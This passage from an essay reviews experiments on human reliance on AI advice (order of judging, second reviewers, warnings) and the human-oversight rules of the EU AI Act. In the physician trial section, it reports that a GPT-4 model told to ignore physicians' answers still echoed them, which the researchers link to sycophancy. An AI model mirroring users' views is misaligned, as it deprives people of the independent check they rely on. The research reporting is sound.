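Only 25 of the 150 adopted the AI's wrong rating. Since the scale had three points, another 67 must have settled on "medium", which the researchers counted as wrong. Moving to the middle is reasonable when a source of unknown quality contradicts you, so the fall in accuracy is partly a result of the scoring.

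In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers judged nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. In the three cases the AI got wrong, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave ratings nine or ten points closer to what the evidence suggested than people who saw it from the start. But after seeing the AI's rating, 31% of those who had judged first handled all three cases correctly, compared with 30% of the other group.

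Other experiments have been more encouraging. In one by Green and Chen, cited by Agudo and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, and they were most accurate when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. In another, by Buçinca and colleagues, wrong advice about food misled people less if they had already given their own answer. So judging first reliably keeps errors in the advice out of people's first judgement, but only sometimes out of their final decision.

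### Showing the AI's answer only after a disagreement

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), Kokje, Lermer and colleagues had people decide whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. In one experiment, 86 people each judged 40 pairs without the AI, 40 with its answer on screen from the start, and 40 in which they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs.

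| Share of all answers | AI's answer shown from the start | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| AI right, person's final answer wrong | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| AI wrong, person's final answer the same | 2.1% | 2.8% |

The two arrangements did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. That fits how people treated the advice they saw, but in this experiment people who judged first saw it only when they had already reached the opposite answer, so they were bound to resist it more. The result reverses when every pair is counted, as in the table. People who judged first rejected fewer of the AI's right answers and more often ended up with the same wrong answer as the AI.

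Most of those shared mistakes came from pairs on which the person had independently made the same error as the AI, so no disagreement prompted a second look. When people disagreed with the AI, they handled it fairly well, keeping 84% of their right answers and giving up 59% of their wrong ones. The AI was wrong about only three pairs in each block of 40, so the figures for its mistakes are less certain than the rest.

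Another experiment by Kokje and colleagues shows the trade-off they describe more clearly. People could ask for the AI's answer, and did so for about 27% of pairs. When they didn't ask, they did better on pairs the AI would have got wrong and worse on pairs it would have got right.

### When the AI gives the second opinion

The order can also matter because it can affect the AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians diagnose up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4. They had instructed the model to analyse each case itself, list where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, and comment on each diagnosis. They randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's analysis before answering, and 43 to answer first and then have the chance to revise.

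Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% afterward. The three-point difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by almost nine points. The AI alone scored 87% (the abstract gives 90%).

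These results are compatible with those of Agudo and colleagues, because seeing an AI's answer early tends to help when the answer is right and hurt when it is wrong. The experiments with criminal cases looked at wrong answers separately, while the trial averaged over the answers of an AI that outscored unaided physicians, so the trial doesn't show which order is better for catching the AI's mistakes. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

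Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The model had instructions to disregard these answers in its own analysis, but they seem to have influenced it anyway. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% when the model had gone first. Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy. A patient who wants a chatbot to check her doctor's diagnosis may therefore get a more independent answer if she describes her symptoms and test results but leaves the diagnosis out.

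### Letting a second person settle disagreements

If people judge first but then give up right answers, an organisation can collect the human and AI answers separately and have someone else resolve any conflict. Agudo and colleagues suggest something similar. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a version they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI system each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
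2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and that answer decides.

For a yes-or-no question, suppose that each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and that all errors are independent. The final answer is then right with probability

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The terms cover three cases: the first person and the AI are both right; the first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person agrees with the first person; or the AI is right, the first person is wrong, and the second person agrees with the AI.

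| People right | AI right | Procedure right | Cases that need the second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 80.5% | 40% |
| 70% | 95% | 88.9% | 32% |

As in the simulated eye screening in Seoul, two people overrule the AI only if both oppose it. In this example, they both oppose 49% of its mistakes and 9% of its right answers. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the procedure corrects 12.3 mistakes per 100 cases and overturns 6.8 right answers, so it is more accurate than the AI or either person alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the procedure corrects 2.5 mistakes and overturns 8.6 right answers, so it is less accurate than the AI alone.

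The procedure beats the AI alone only if

a < h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

If two people who are each right 70% of the time independently agree, there is an 84% chance that they are right. That chance rises to 94% if each is right 80% of the time, and to 99% if each is right 90% of the time. Their votes can therefore improve on a very accurate AI only if they are very accurate too.

### How the procedure did on real decisions

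Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers simulated the procedure using answers that people had given without AI, trying every possible pair of people on each case. They then compared the results with the answers of people who had received the AI's advice.

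The procedure was more accurate than people deciding with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and about 4.5 on average. It required the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The comparison favours the procedure in one respect, since it could draw on two people while each person with AI advice decided alone.

Its advantage came from how it resolved disagreements:

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | AI right | AI wrong |
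|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Person with AI advice ended up right | 34% | 80% |
| Second person was right | 71% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. The second person had no first answer to defend and so, when the AI was right, sided with it much more often. If someone who is right 70% of the time responded to disagreements at the rates in the table, advice from an AI that is right 75% of the time would raise that person's accuracy to only 74%, compared with 80.5% for the procedure.

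But the procedure was worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong (last column), the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. If errors were independent, the second person would have been right equally often in both columns. Instead, the second person's accuracy fell from 71% to 47%, which shows that people and AI tended to err on the same cases, as the retina specialists and the AI did in Seoul.

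The averages also imply that the procedure was no more accurate overall than the AI. Siding with the AI in every disagreement would have been right in 21 of every 34, and the second person was also right in about 21 (0.71 × 21 + 0.47 × 13). The procedure did beat the AI on some datasets. Berger and colleagues also have reasons beyond accuracy for involving people, such as legal accountability and keeping human skills from declining.

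The procedure hardly helped with judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative. It also did worse than AI advice in three of 16 comparisons in which the AI explained its answers. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone got these right 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI, so the second person's opinion was little better than chance.

The second person's accuracy therefore matters a great deal. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the least accurate people gained 17 points over AI advice when a top performer settled their disagreements, and even the most accurate gained nearly 6. When one of the weakest performers settled them, results were 1 to 3 points worse than with AI advice. Since most cases never reach the second person, an organisation can save its best and most expensive expert for that role.

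### Warning people about mistakes

Warning people about AI error is much cheaper than getting a second person's opinion. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several warnings in a simulated medical task. Participants decided whether tissue samples showed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. For each of the first 60 samples, they saw an AI recommendation. It was right for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, including five with that mix.

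The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong:

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 175 students | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second, 198 people | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
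| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third, 243 people | Same warning as in the second | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Same warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who read that the AI was "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than people who read no message, but only in the second half of the samples with AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise an AI's errors than its accuracy. Their data support this only weakly, because the "20% wrong" group did not differ significantly from the group who read "80% correct".

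The general warning worked in the second experiment. In the third, it did not work while the AI was on. People with the AI made about eight times as many errors as people without it, whether or not they had read the warning. After the AI was switched off, people who had not read the warning still made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, but people who had read it did not. This suggests that the warning made people less likely to keep repeating the AI's mistake, though the direct comparison between people with and without the warning was not significant.

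Participants followed the AI's mistakes even though many knew it could be wrong. In the first experiment, people who had read nothing about its accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time. This was closer to the true figure of 17% than the other groups' estimates, yet these people made the most errors. In the third experiment, more than four in five people with the AI said they had noticed mistakes.

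Knowing how often an AI is wrong doesn't tell a person which answers are wrong. Here people could identify the errors by looking at the cells, and the warnings in the first experiment did not noticeably reduce accuracy on samples the AI got right. A patient who can't check a recommendation herself can only respond to a general warning by trusting all the system's recommendations a little less. She would learn more from a warning that the system does badly with her condition or wasn't given her earlier scans.

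### Rules that require human checks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (SpringLex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024).

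The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by matching faces to a database. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 14(5) bars organisations from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

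These rules do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including remote biometric identification, until 2 December 2027. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products.

The experiments on warnings suggest that awareness is a weak safeguard. In *Whose Bias Is It, Anyway?*, De Cooman (2024) makes a similar criticism of Article 14 and argues that authorities should have to show that their staff did not over-rely on AI. De Cooman writes about competition enforcement, where AI can look for signs that companies are secretly fixing prices. Officials can open an investigation or carry out a surprise inspection based on such signs.

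The scholar De Cooman proposes a "four-eyes" rule, under which a separate team would check how investigators had used the AI. France and Belgium already separate the officials who investigate companies from those who decide on fines, so the latter could do the checking. The European Commission combines the two roles, so De Cooman suggests giving the task to its hearing officer, who already protects companies' procedural rights.

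### Independence or a second signature

A four-eyes rule can provide a reviewer who has no career or past work invested in the case. A team that has spent two years on a case has reasons to defend it that an outside reviewer lacks. But the reviewer still starts with the investigators' file and the AI's alert, much as the second readers in breast screening started with someone else's marks, so the review is not independent of the earlier conclusions.

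The two-person rule for biometric matches comes closer, because each person must verify the match separately. But Article 14(5) does not require either person to compare the faces before learning that the AI considers them a match, or to decide without knowing the other's verdict. Under the Act's preamble, one of the two can be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. An organisation could therefore comply by having two people click to confirm the match on the same screen.

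The face-matching experiment gives a rough idea of how much it matters that two checkers make independent errors. People who saw the AI's answer from the start went along with about 28% of its wrong answers and rejected about 6% of its right ones. If two such people checked every match and made independent errors, both would confirm only about 8% of the wrong matches, and at least one would reject about 12% of the right ones. If the same faces fooled both of them, they could jointly confirm as many as 28% of the wrong matches, the same as one person alone. The 28% and 6% rates include cases in which the AI said the faces were different, so these estimates are only illustrative.

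A rule can also require a second signature in the wrong cases. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. If an official changes its estimate, a different person must validate the change. Officials disagree with the system in only 3.2% of cases, though, like the American judges, they might often have agreed with it anyway. Checking only disagreements makes it easier for officials to accept the system's estimate, and means that nobody reviews the mistakes that the official and the system share.

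An organisation could measure whether its reviewers are independent by having them record a judgement before they see the AI's answer, and by mixing in test cases with known answers, including some the AI gets wrong. The share of those mistakes that reviewers catch would be the kind of evidence De Cooman asks for, which a list of signatures can't provide.

### A single decision without feedback

None of these studies followed someone through a major personal decision, so we can only infer that their findings apply to one. A house buyer or a patient makes the decision once, can't run test cases and may never learn which advice was right. But they can still control the order in which people and AI systems see each other's answers.

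Before asking an AI system for a valuation, the house buyer could write down her own figure, her reasons and what would make her decide against buying. Agudo and colleagues' results suggest that this would keep the system from influencing her first judgement but might not stop her from abandoning it afterwards. She could at least see from her note how far she had changed her figure, and ask which new fact had led her to change it. If the system had only repeated its valuation with more confidence, she would have little reason to change hers. Writing down a guess is less useful for a patient who knows nothing about her condition, though she could still record which risks she is willing to accept.

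She could then ask the surveyor for a valuation without mentioning the AI system's. Once the surveyor has answered, she could show them the system's reasons and ask for a response. She would then have an opinion formed without the system's answer, as well as an expert's view of its arguments. If the surveyor changes the figure, she will know both valuations, whereas asking in the opposite order would give her only the one made after seeing the system's reasons.

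If the two disagree about something serious, such as whether the house has subsidence, a third opinion would follow the logic of Berger and colleagues' procedure. The third person should be the best expert she can afford, and should inspect the house before hearing what the others think. But she can't know whether the AI system is accurate enough that its opinion should outweigh those of two people. A majority vote also doesn't account for how much worse it is to buy a bad house than to lose a good one. That difference can justify letting a single advisor veto the purchase.

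None of these arrangements catches a mistake that everyone makes. If the surveyor and the AI system give similar figures, the buyer could ask whether both relied on the same sales records. If they did, she could pay for an inspection instead of a third valuation.
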